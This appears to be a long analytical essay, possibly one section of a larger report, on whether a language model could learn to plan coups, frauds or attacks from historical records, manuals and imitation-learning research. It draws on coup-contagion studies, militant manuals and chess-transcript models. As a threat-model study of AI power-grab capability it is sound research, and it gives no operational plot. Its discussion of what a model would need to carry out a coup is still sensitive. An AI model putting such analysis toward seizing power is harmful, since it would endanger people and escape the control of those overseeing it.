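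A person who learned about fraud only from exposed cases would probably overestimate how often it is caught. They would also struggle to work out why those fraudsters were caught. If every known fraudster had lied to the auditors, that lie might look like the mistake that exposed them, though undetected fraudsters may have lied to auditors too. According to Krakovsky, Denrell makes the same point about success by telling students that all successful executives brush their teeth.

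### Could a well-read model correct for the gaps?

A language model has probably read a good deal about selection bias and could try to allow for it. For a success rate this is easy if the model knows how likely successes and failures are to enter the record. Writing r for the recorded rate, one can turn the formula round:

true success rate = r·f / (r·f + (1 − r)·s)

In the earlier example, this corrects the recorded 52% to 30%. But the result is only as accurate as the estimate of f. In that example, 40% of failures entered the record. A reader who assumed 80% would get 46%, and one who assumed 20% would get 18%.

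Good estimates of f are rare. Ben Hammou et al. and Dyck et al. both got theirs by comparing an ordinary record with a more thorough one, which takes either extensive searching or a chance event like Andersen's collapse. Nobody has done this for most countries or most kinds of power grab.

A careful reader can also learn from missing results. In Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model, a rational company that knows an earlier one took on the project, but sees no result, will suspect that it failed. Suppose the company is initially 50% confident that the project is good. Suppose also that good projects succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, and that 90% of successes and 40% of failures become visible. Seeing no result should then lower the company's confidence to about 36%. However, the company can infer this only because it knows that somebody tried. Readers of coup histories can't do the same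 for abandoned plots, because they don't know how many officers planned coups and then dropped them.

A language model may start with a more distorted picture of coups than a political scientist. A dataset gives each coup one entry, but training text may include thousands of pages about a famous coup and a single paragraph about an obscure one. Hirshleifer and Plotkin give the example of a thousand start-ups, of which one grows as large as Google and the rest fail. People talk constantly about the success and hardly notice any one of the failures. A model could avoid this distortion by consulting a dataset instead of relying on its general impression, but it would have to realise that it needed to.

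A model's main advantage is that it can read so much. Ben Hammou and colleagues found their missing plots largely by searching memoirs, archives and old newspapers in two languages, and a model could do that for many more countries. It would still find mainly the plots that a government uncovered or a participant chose to describe.

Correcting a rate also doesn't reveal what happened in the missing cases. If the colonel deciding whether to confide in a garrison commander learns that plots succeed 30% of the time, not 52%, that is a good reason to be more reluctant to plot at all. But it doesn't help the colonel decide whether to trust the commander, because it doesn't show whether the missing plots failed through betrayal or for some other reason. A model could guess from the recorded failures, but the missing ones may have been quite different.

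According to one prominent argument, people rebel because the state marginalises their ethnic group. In *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, Lewis used unusual evidence on all the armed groups that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those usually missing from the record because they failed before committing much violence. Lewis found that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when groups first formed and mattered only once they existed. Knowing how many groups were missing would have been enough to correct the number of rebellions, but not to show that the explanation needed correcting too.

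## Have plotters and militants learned from earlier cases?

People have been recommending the record of past power grabs to ambitious readers for at least five hundred years. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, the Florentine diplomat Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers to "read histories, and study there the actions of illustrious men" so they could repeat the victories and avoid the defeats. He wrote that famous commanders had done the same, with Alexander the Great imitating Achilles, Caesar imitating Alexander, and Scipio imitating Cyrus of Persia. Achilles comes from epic poetry, and modern historians regard the life of Cyrus that Machiavelli had in mind as largely fiction. If Machiavelli was right about these men, fictional accounts can be useful too.

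Machiavelli thought a ruler should prepare through action as well as reading, by drilling troops and by hunting, which taught him to understand terrain. He also praised Philopoemen, a Greek general who would stop on country outings and ask his friends what they should do if an enemy held the next hill. This exercise falls somewhere between reading and practice, because no troops move but a friend can point out what is wrong with a bad answer.

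In the *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli complained that no prince or republic relied on the ancients in politics or war, though lawyers and doctors did in their work. But past cases are somewhat easier to learn from in medicine, because doctors see many patients with the same illness and often find out fairly soon whether a treatment worked.

Francesco Guicciardini, a younger Florentine who continued to hold high office after Machiavelli lost his, was more sceptical. In the *Ricordi*, his collection of maxims, he wrote, "It is most misleading to judge by examples." He thought examples were useless unless they matched in every respect, because a tiny difference between two cases can change the outcome enormously. He compared people who cited the Romans at every turn, when their own city was nothing like Rome, to someone expecting an ass to run like a horse.

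Guicciardini probably meant that an example helps only a reader who can tell which differences matter, which he said takes a sharp eye. Taken literally, his statement would make examples useless to everyone, since no two cases match in every respect. It would also make experience useless, which he valued highly. In *Guicciardini Refutes Machiavelli* (2013), a selection of his writings with commentary, he remarked that war takes "a flood of money impossible to imagine without personal experience". He also noticed that it is hard to tell which differences matter because historians leave out whatever everyone knew at the time, such as what powers officials had or how the army was organised, so later readers can't check whether the case resembles their own.

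The plotters of Gabon's 1964 coup may have been misled by a recent example, as Guicciardini worried people would be. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* mentions a suggestion that they expected outsiders to accept their coup, as outsiders had accepted an earlier one in the neighbouring Republic of Congo. Instead, France intervened and put the president, Léon M'ba, back in office.

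### Do coups spread?

The strategist Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016) offered plotters more practical guidance than Roman history. Luttwak knew of only one case in which he thought someone had provably used it. In 1972 Moroccan air force pilots attacked the plane carrying King Hassan II, in a plot led by the defence minister, General Mohamed Oufkir. The king survived and Oufkir died. According to Luttwak, an annotated copy of the handbook turned up afterwards.

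The annotations show that somebody read the book carefully, but not whether it helped. Oufkir's failure doesn't show that the book was no help, since about half of all coup attempts fail. Investigators search plotters' belongings only after a coup fails, so if other plotters used the handbook and won, there might be no evidence of it.

Political scientists have looked for signs of learning in the pattern of coups. If plotters copy one another, a coup in one country should make coups elsewhere more likely, an effect known as contagion. The idea became popular again in 2021, when António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of an epidemic of coups. But coups can cluster without spreading, because countries prone to coups are often neighbours, and a common shock, such as a fall in the price of a crop they all export, could destabilise several at once.

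*Are coups really contagious?* (Powell and Ben Hammou, Good Authority, 2021) summarises early studies, which disagreed about whether a coup in one country makes coups in others more likely. A worldwide study from 1975 found that it does, and research on Africa found the same among neighbours. But a study of 106 years of Latin American history found that a coup made one in a neighbouring country less likely.

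Results like these can depend on choices researchers must make before they start, such as how many years the effect may take to appear, which countries count as connected, and which other causes of coups to allow for. Each combination of choices produces a different statistical model and a different estimate. With twenty optional variables to include or leave out, there are 2²⁰ possible models, or just over a million. A researcher who tries only a few of them could easily settle on one that happens to show contagion.

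Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, dealt with this by using extreme bounds analysis. They ran every combination of choices, nearly 1.2 million models in all, and looked at the whole distribution of estimates. A real effect should keep appearing as the choices change, so one that appears only with a particular time limit or set of variables may be a product of those choices. The results clearly counted against coup contagion.

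The same method did find that events involving large crowds spread from country to country, which shows that it can detect contagion. Miller and colleagues argue that the mechanisms that spread mass events are unlikely to work for coups, which small elites lead. This makes sense because people deciding whether to join a protest learn a lot from seeing a crowd form somewhere else, but a few officers planning in secret learn much less from it about whether their own colleagues will join them.

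The 1.2 million models are less impressive than they sound, because they all use the same data on past coups. Running more models reduces the risk that a result depends on a lucky choice of model, but it can't make up for anything missing from the data.

Interviews with plotters support this. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) draws on conversations with West African officers who had plotted and attempted coups. The officers knew about coups in other countries but did not consider them relevant to their own plans, which depended on domestic conditions, especially in the army. This also fits Singh's own theory, which treats a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers.

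Plotters' accounts of their own reasons aren't always reliable. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who explained convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but who had in fact begun plotting years earlier. Officers may play down foreign models in the same way. But the interviews and the statistics have different weaknesses, so their agreement still counts as evidence.

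### Learning without contagion

Even if coups don't spread between countries, plotters may still learn from earlier coups in their own. Singh points out that the eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were among those with the most attempts since 1950. There had been sixteen in Sudan since independence, and nine each in Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau. Officers there didn't need to look abroad for proof that a coup could work or for guidance on how to carry one out. A country that has had a successful coup is also more likely to have further attempts. This could be because its officers learned from the first one, or equally because the poverty and weak institutions that led to it are still there.

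Learning can also take longer than most studies allow, as Ben Hammou and Powell argued in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* in December 2025. They say that statistical models typically look for contagion within one to three years. Their main example is the Free Officers, the Egyptian officers who overthrew King Farouk in 1952. Sympathisers abroad waited until the group's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had become a hero across the region, partly through his handling of the Suez Crisis in 1956. Officers in Iraq succeeded in 1958, six years after the Egyptian coup. Coups in Yemen and Libya that probably drew on the same example came ten and seventeen years after it.

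Allowing for delays this long makes the claim harder to test, because almost every coup follows another within seventeen years. But the Iraqi and Libyan plotters also called themselves Free Officers, which is better evidence than timing. They would hardly have chosen that name if the Egyptian example had meant nothing to them.

The government's response can also hide learning. Suppose a coup in a neighboring country doubles the number of plots, but the alarmed ruler halves the share of plots that lead to an attempt. The number of attempts stays the same, so counting attempts would show no effect, although both sides have learned. Something like this may have happened after 1952. Officers in Jordan and Saudi Arabia also wanted to follow Nasser, but their governments, with American and British help, were better prepared and stopped them.

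A failed coup may also deter officers elsewhere from attempting one. Some observers think France's intervention in Gabon had this effect across much of French-speaking Africa. If foreign successes encourage some plotters and foreign failures discourage others, the two effects could partly cancel out.

The biggest problem with using contagion studies to judge vicarious experience is that they measure how often people attempt coups and provide little evidence of how well they carry them out. Plotters could become much more skilful without attempting coups more often. In Africa, 11 of the 16 attempts that Ben Hammou and Powell count since 2020 succeeded, compared with about half of all attempts there since 1960. This might be a sign that plotters have improved, but it is a weak one, because if the true success rate were still one half, 16 attempts would produce at least 11 successes about one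 time in ten. Governments may also have become weaker or more unpopular.

In 2021 Ben Hammou and Powell wrote that the plotters behind that year's coups were probably not picking up tactics from one another. Recent plotters may instead have learned that they are likely to get away with a coup. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe after its 2017 coup or Chad after the army took over in 2021, and coup leaders in Burkina Faso and Mali have become popular well beyond their own countries. In Benin, where soldiers attempted a coup in December 2025, support for army rule rose from less than 11% in 2013 to about a third.

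These are good reasons for a plotter to feel encouraged, but they don't show that any particular plotter noticed them. Plotters who did notice learned about consequences, which in Bandura's theory affect people's willingness to act more than their ability. A colonel who sees a neighbouring junta keep power without sanctions has more reason to try a coup, but is no better at judging whether to trust the garrison commander.

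### Rulers learn too

Rulers have good reason to learn from other people's experience of coups, because they may not survive finding the best defence by trial and error. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* (Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, 2015) cites a study of what happened to West African leaders when they lost power or afterwards, between 1960 and 2004. Opponents killed 14 of them, drove 17 into exile and arrested 21, in total more than 70% of the leaders in the study.

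Böhmelt and colleagues tested whether rulers do this by looking at counterbalancing, the practice of dividing a country's soldiers among rival forces so that no single commander can easily seize power. They measured it by the effective number of military organisations:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is one organisation's share of the country's soldiers. A country with a single army scores 1, and one with two equal forces scores 2. If one force has 90% of the soldiers and the other has 10%, the score is only about 1.2, because the small force could do little to stop the large one.

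They then asked whether a country's score depended on the previous year's scores in similar countries, after controlling for its own previous score, wealth, wars and several other factors. They counted two countries as similar if neither was a democracy or, in a second version, if both had experienced coup attempts, with more weight on pairs whose latest attempts were close together in time. The data covered 145 countries between 1976 and 2005.

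Rulers seemed to follow countries with a similar history of coups. Böhmelt and colleagues found no reliable sign that rulers also followed other non-democracies in general when both groups were in the same model. This is roughly what Guicciardini would have advised, since a ruler who has survived a coup attempt probably has more to learn from others who have faced one than from autocrats in general.

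The effect is small. If the average score of a country's peers rises by one, the models predict that its own score will rise by 0.01 to 0.03 the following year and by 0.04 to 0.10 in the long run. A ruler with a single army could achieve the long-run change by moving 2% to 5% of its soldiers to a separate force. The study can't easily distinguish rulers who learned what works from rulers who copied what others were doing. Some pressure that affected all coup-prone countries at once might also explain part of the result. Böhmelt and colleagues leave open whether a defence that works in one country works in another.

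Rulers seem to pay attention to coups in other countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that within a day of the 2023 coup in Gabon, President Paul Biya of neighbouring Cameroon had reshuffled important defence officials. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, accepted the retirement of twelve generals on the day of the coup. After the Zimbabwean army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, quickly announced a pay rise for soldiers. Some of this may be coincidence, since Kagame had already changed the army's leadership a few months earlier. But Good Authority reports that, across many countries, arrests for coup plotting rise after coup attempts in neighbouring countries.

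A published method of seizing power may lose value as the people it threatens read about it. Luttwak's publisher claims that the handbook "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world". Publishers have an interest in exaggerating the influence of their books, but a reviewer in the Times Literary Supplement also thought that readers could learn as much from it about stopping a coup as about carrying one out. Rulers can use what they read more easily than plotters can, because they can reorganise an army openly, while a plotter who tries out an idea risks arrest.

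Publication makes some lessons less useful than others. A trick that relies on surprise may work only until the government hears of it. A lesson about why soldiers abandon a government they think is losing would keep more of its value, because no ruler can easily change that behaviour. Some rulers will also knowingly leave themselves exposed, because counterbalancing, one defence against coups, can make an army worse at fighting foreign enemies and may raise the risk of civil war.

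### What militants gain from manuals

Manuals of violence have had far more readers than Luttwak's handbook is ever likely to have among generals. Militant groups have spread them online for decades, and many people feared that the manuals would let anyone with an internet connection become a competent terrorist. The political scientist Michael Kenney examined whether this was true during five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain for the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). Kenney interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo Bay detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts, and compared their accounts with court documents and news reports.

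Kenney uses the ancient Greek words techne and metis for two kinds of knowledge. Techne is declarative, technical knowledge that people can write down in small, explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. Metis is the practical cunning that people develop by doing something themselves, and it varies from place to place. For example, someone who knows how to survive as a guerrilla in Afghanistan may not know how to avoid attention in London.

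*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) concludes that the internet spreads techne (technical knowledge) well but is not particularly useful for passing on metis (practical skill gained through experience). Militants could read detailed instructions and remain incompetent. Guicciardini compared knowledge that its owner can't use to treasure in a chest that one may never open.

The attackers who failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, but in Kenney's account they were less competent than the petty criminals behind the London bombings of 2005, which killed 56 people, including the four bombers. In another of Kenney's examples, two of the men whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the attacks of September 11, 2001, were veterans of its Afghan camps and the war in Bosnia, but they could barely rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish pilot training.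 Their replacements had lived in Germany for years and already knew English and how to get by in a Western city.

This evidence supports the rehearsal objection, though less firmly than the examples make it seem. Attackers fail for many reasons, and the groups that Kenney compared differed in more than experience. Two of the London bombers had trained in Pakistan, so they had formal instruction as well as local knowledge. The two veterans had plenty of practice, but in the wrong kind of fighting. Their case shows that practice, like studying manuals, can fail to transfer.

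English and the routines of renting an apartment were serious obstacles for the two veterans, but a language model has read a great deal about both. Text is probably a worse source for other kinds of metis, such as sensing that a neighbour has become suspicious. The replacement pilots already had many of the component skills, in Bandura's term, when they joined the plot, and instruction helps most when the learner has those skills.

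Militants can't easily make up for weak metis by practising, because practice may attract the police. But if they don't practise, they make mistakes that give them away later. This dilemma gets worse as the authorities become more vigilant. Police officers have metis of their own from years of working in the same streets, and can often recognise when something is wrong.

### Does generative AI make a better manual?

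Kenney was writing about documents on a website. Readers can't ask a document to clarify something they've misunderstood or to adapt its advice to their circumstances. Chatbots can do both, at least in principle, which addresses part of Guicciardini's objection to examples, but they still can't give the user practice.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) assessed the evidence in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, published in the May issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal from the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that terrorists were increasingly using generative AI, which makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and could speed up research on targets. But most of this research was already possible with a search engine, and they found only limited evidence that the technology had significantly improved anyone's ability to carry out attacks.

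They give several reasons for this. Terrorists tend to prefer cheap, simple and reliable methods, and rarely experiment with cutting-edge ones. The more exotic weapons that people worry about still require great skill. Chatbots also make mistakes, and using one may leave evidence for the police. Politicians were already giving similar warnings about devastating terrorist cyber-attacks by 2009, but the researchers know of no destructive cyber-attack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

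Past false alarms are only a moderate reason to be cautious about new alarms, because AI is improving much faster than most earlier technologies did. The failure to find a large effect is also less reassuring because few people have looked for one. The article cites a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed, in passing, what terrorists gain from easier access to information.

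Other analysts disagree about how worried to be. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", but it quotes the May article in support, so the two aren't fully independent. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a notable rise during 2025 in incidents where violent extremists used AI tools to plan, research and prepare attacks. In July 2026 CTC Sentinel itself published a more pessimistic article by Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism. According to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), Hadley's article identified significant gaps in AI safety that terrorists could exploit.

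Glazzard and colleagues expected use to rise, so the increase doesn't contradict them. People who plan attacks now use chatbots for much the same reasons as everyone else, and some of them would have found the same information elsewhere. To show that AI had made them more capable, researchers would need to find attackers who succeeded at something they would otherwise have failed at. That is hard to show from a handful of cases, especially when the chat logs police find are mainly those of people they have caught.

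## Can a model gain skill from records of what others did?

Militants who studied manuals often stayed incompetent, but none of them could read millions of examples, as a language model can. If a model can gain practical skill from other people's actions at all, it should do so most easily when the record lists every action, as the transcript of a chess game does. The transcript also gives the result, and both players can see the whole board.

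### Learning chess from transcripts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games drawn from about a billion played on Lichess, a free online chess server, over ten months of 2023. The models learned only to predict the next character of a game transcript, without being given the rules or shown a board. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

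Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. On a typical rating scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%. But the model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its training games.

An imitator can beat the people it imitates because their mistakes partly cancel out. A trained model gives each possible next move a probability. At a temperature setting of 1, it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest are spread evenly over six different mistakes. A model that has learned these proportions gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. It finds the best move 40% of the time at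 a temperature of 1, like the average player, and almost every time near 0, because more players chose that move than any other.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it learned from. At a temperature of 1, even a perfect imitator can expect only the average of its players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. In practice, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by about two percentage points for the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. The gains were much larger in a few positions, probably ones where many weak players would blunder, each in a different way.

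The vote fails when players make the same mistake. If the 60% in the example had all played the same bad move, the model would play it every time and do worse than the average player it learned from. The vote also helps less when players are better and more alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this limited the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500, because those players chose from a narrower range of moves in common positions. They also warn that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

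In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on what they wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model could also combine facts from different experts. If one historian knows which regiment guarded a palace and another knows that its officers had gone unpaid, a model trained on both historians' work could connect the two facts.

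Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, with lawyers, for example, writing most of the text about law. Accounts of power grabs don't meet this condition very well, because the people who know most about a plot have the most reason to keep quiet, while journalists and novelists who have never taken part in one write about plots freely.

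More recent chess models have the same basic limitation. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It beat every other public imitation-only model that Badanin tested, including one 13 times its size, and reached a rating of 1837. That rating comes from games against a deliberately weakened chess engine and isn't on the same scale as the players' ratings, so it doesn't show whether the model surpassed them.

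Badanin also cites a model of similar size that reached a rating of 2895. The two models' ratings are on different scales, but Badanin agrees that this one is far stronger. Neither model looked ahead through possible continuations, but the stronger one had learned from an engine's estimates of how good each possible move was. A transcript contains only the moves people chose, whereas the engine's estimates also cover the moves they could have chosen instead. An ideal record of a coup would likewise include the options the plotters rejected.

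General-purpose language models were presumably trained on many chess games too, but mixed in with a great deal of other text. In a 2025 test that Badanin cites, none of the models tested could beat a program that imitates players rated about 1100. Newer models may well play better, but the result suggests that having some records of a skill in the training text isn't enough to make a model good at it, and accounts of coups probably make up a very small share of that text.

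### Situations missing from the record

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested what happens when a record leaves out one kind of situation. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check, which is a direct attack on the king that the other player must answer at once. They then showed the models the first check in games they had not seen. In 65% to 68% of these games, the model's highest-rated legal reply was the one the player had chosen. For models with normal training, the figure was 68% to 71%, so the gap in the record did little harm to how well the models ranked legal replies.

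The models didn't reliably distinguish legal replies from illegal ones. In a related experiment, the transcripts still included players' replies to being in check, but a model wasn't trained on them. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. It could still choose well among the legal replies if someone else ruled out the illegal ones.

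Once the researchers restored the missing training, the models caught up using less than 1% of the data that a new model would have needed, or 3% to 7.5% including a warm-up period. But their learning was narrow. About three thousand examples of replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, raised the probability that one model gave to legal moves in such positions from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%.

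This counts somewhat against the rehearsal objection, because a model that knows a lot about similar situations may need little practice for a new one. But three thousand examples would be hard to find if the new situation is the moment an army discovers a plot. An AI could probably get some from simulations, if it could make the simulations realistic enough.

### How small mistakes grow

A model that imitates people can also get into situations that the people avoided. Suppose it learns to drive by copying a good driver, who keeps to the middle of the lane. If the model makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a position that its recordings rarely cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

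*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, the model's expected number of mistakes grows as εT². Here T is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the chance that the model makes the wrong choice at a given step in the situations the expert would encounter.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) analyses a way to reduce the compounding of mistakes when a model imitates an expert. The model acts, an expert shows what to do in each situation the model reaches, and the model also trains on those answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly as εT, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps, provided the expert could recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps.

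Suppose that ε is 0.01 and T is 100.

| Case | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The model recovers from each mistake at once | εT = 1 |
| The model never recovers from its first mistake | About 37 |
| Worst-case bound | εT² = 100 |

The figure of 37 is the sum, over all 100 steps, of 1 − 0.99ᵗ, the chance that the model has made a mistake by step t. The model can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so the worst-case bound rules nothing out here. It only shows that being right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee doing well.

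One mistake may be enough to ruin a coup, because the plotters can't make the plot secret again after a betrayal. A model that chooses correctly 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. Expert correction then offers no better guarantee than plain imitation, because the expert couldn't rescue the plot either. The model would have to make fewer mistakes or find a plan with fewer steps at which a mistake is fatal.

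*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual way of training language models can remove much of the penalty for long tasks. The older analysis counted only whether each choice was right or wrong. Language models instead train on log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. The sum of these losses over a demonstration is −log of the probability the model gave to the whole sequence, so reducing log loss trains the model to get whole sequences right.

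Foster and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an imitator's chance of departing from the expert at least once during a task shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. In the example above, more demonstrations would reduce the 63%. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, since they took ε as given and asked how much damage it could do. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that the imitators did no worse when the tasks were longer.

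Language models easily meet the condition that the model use the same parameters at every step. The harder conditions are that the model can represent the expert's way of choosing and that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many. In the worst case, the penalty for long tasks also returns.

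How the task is scored also matters. If only the final result counts, as in a coup, the guarantee doesn't depend on the task's length T, but if every step adds to the score, the possible loss still grows with T. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines models that can't represent the expert and finds a limit to how far any efficient training method can keep their errors from building up.

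### Acting without the other person's knowledge

The guarantee also assumes that the model has access to whatever the expert's choice depended on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what can go wrong when it doesn't. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert's choices learns to predict that whichever box someone opens will contain the prize.

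That prediction is sound for the expert. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true chance is one half. It treats its own guess as evidence, as if the guess came from someone who knew the answer.

This mistake can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also used five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best, and played it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that counts its own choice of a machine as evidence multiplies by six the odds that this machine, rather than any given other, is the best. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the imitator cuts those odds to a third, which still leaves them at twice their starting value. The imitator is therefore more confident in the machine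 after losing on it than it was before choosing it.

The researchers ran this imitator three times, for twenty rounds each. In two of the runs, it mostly played one of the worse machines. When they made it learn only from the payouts, not from its own choices, it had largely settled on the best machine by the end of all three runs.

More records wouldn't solve the problem if they all omit the same information. Suppose that plotters in past coups approached garrison commanders only after a mutual friend had vouched for them, and that nobody wrote this down. A model would learn that commanders usually agree to join. If it then approached a commander, it might take its own decision as a sign that the commander was sympathetic.

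The effect can be negligible if the situation reveals what the expert knew, as a chessboard does. Reinforcement learning probably also reduces it, because the model sees the results of its own actions. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so today's models may rarely make this mistake at tasks they have practised, but they haven't practised coups.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

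A model that lacks someone else's knowledge may be able to find things out for itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to do this without running any experiments during training. In one test, an expert changed each of five variables in turn to see which others it affected, then used the results to maximize one variable. The model trained only on recordings of this.

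In all the training recordings, changing variable D had no effect on variable E. The researchers then gave the model new systems in which E depended strongly on D. It ran its own experiments, found the connection and scored close to the maximum. In a version with ten variables, the researchers marked five as relevant each time. The model learned to test just those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

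Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They put four worked examples of a similar task in its prompt, and the property that mattered in these examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could identify a third property as the one that mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

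These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues. In the five-variable test, the expert had no secret knowledge, because everything behind the final choice came from experiments in the recording. A lot of ordinary text is like this. A scientific paper or a programmer's account of fixing a bug describes what someone tried and what happened, and often explains why. A model that has read many such accounts could well have learned how to investigate an unfamiliar situation, so it would depend less on finding a matching earlier case.

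But the model in these tests could change any variable without risk. A plotter can also experiment, by hinting at a coup to see whether an officer is loyal, but the officer may report the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues say that learning through action can be much more effective than learning from recordings, and that it is an open question whether their results extend to more complicated systems.

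### How coups and frauds differ from chess

Chess models learn from far more cases than any student of coups could. Zhang and colleagues had about a billion games to draw on, while Powell and Thyne's dataset has 457 coup attempts. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes an earlier chess model that needed only a few million games to make legal moves 99.8% of the time and reach a rating of about 1300, with no sign that it had just memorised games. But that is still thousands of times the number of recorded coup attempts, and the games all had the same rules.

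The comparison with chess slightly understates what a model can learn from coups. Each coup involves many decisions, and a model can also draw on what it has learned from wars, elections and office politics. A chess model also has to generalise from similar positions, because most positions after about the sixteenth move are unique.

Some learners can surpass an expert after only a few demonstrations, but they usually need something more. The method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) depends on the learner's own exploration and assumes that seeking out new situations fits the aim of the task, an assumption that would rarely hold for someone plotting in secret.

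Missing actions are probably a bigger problem than the number of cases. If chess players removed every move they were ashamed of or wanted to keep secret from a collection of their games, a model trained on it would learn to play only the moves that were left. Histories of coups often have similar gaps. They describe the tanks and the broadcast but not the months of private conversations that persuaded soldiers to take part. A model that imitated them might know what a coup looks like from outside but leave out most of the work needed to carry one out.

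Frauds leave better records of what people did, and a model could learn much from the contracts and emails about how to phrase a request or negotiate a deal. But nearly all the fraudsters in the record were caught, and if they shared a mistake that exposed them, a model that averaged over their choices would repeat it.

Chess opponents adapt during a game, but the rules stay the same, and a move that was good in 2023 is still good. Rulers, however, reorganise their armies after a coup in a neighbouring country, and auditors look for the methods used in the last big fraud. The vote that helps a chess model is therefore less useful here, because the most common choice in past cases is also the one that a well-read ruler or auditor is most likely to expect.

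## Can a model gain skill from prose descriptions and advice?

Most accounts of power grabs are prose, unlike a chess transcript, which lists every move. A historian explains why a coup failed, or a retired general gives advice on winning officers over, and the reader has to work out how to apply it. A model can train on such text or read it in a prompt while working on a task, and researchers have tested both.

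### Learning a language from one grammar book

Grammar books are a good way to test whether a model can learn from prose, because translations are easy to mark and some languages hardly appear in training text. One such language is Kalamang, which is spoken in Indonesia and which linguists have only recently documented. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could translate Kalamang after reading a 500-page grammar of it in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible. They separated the translated examples, less than a fifth of the text, from the grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, out of 100, measure overlap with a correct translation.

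| What the prompt contained | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone produced about 85% of the improvement in translation into Kalamang and all of the improvement in translation into English. The explanations seem to help too, since they doubled the score when there were no examples, but they also mention many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. The model was probably using the explanations mostly as an incomplete dictionary. It already knew some Nepali and Guarani, and with those languages it scored up to 4 points higher with just the examples than with the whole book.

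The explanations were some use when the task was about grammar itself. Aycock and colleagues asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with the words in the wrong order. It did best when given the examples plus a standardised description of the language's features, such as its usual word order. So a model can use general statements if they are in a helpful form and suit the task.

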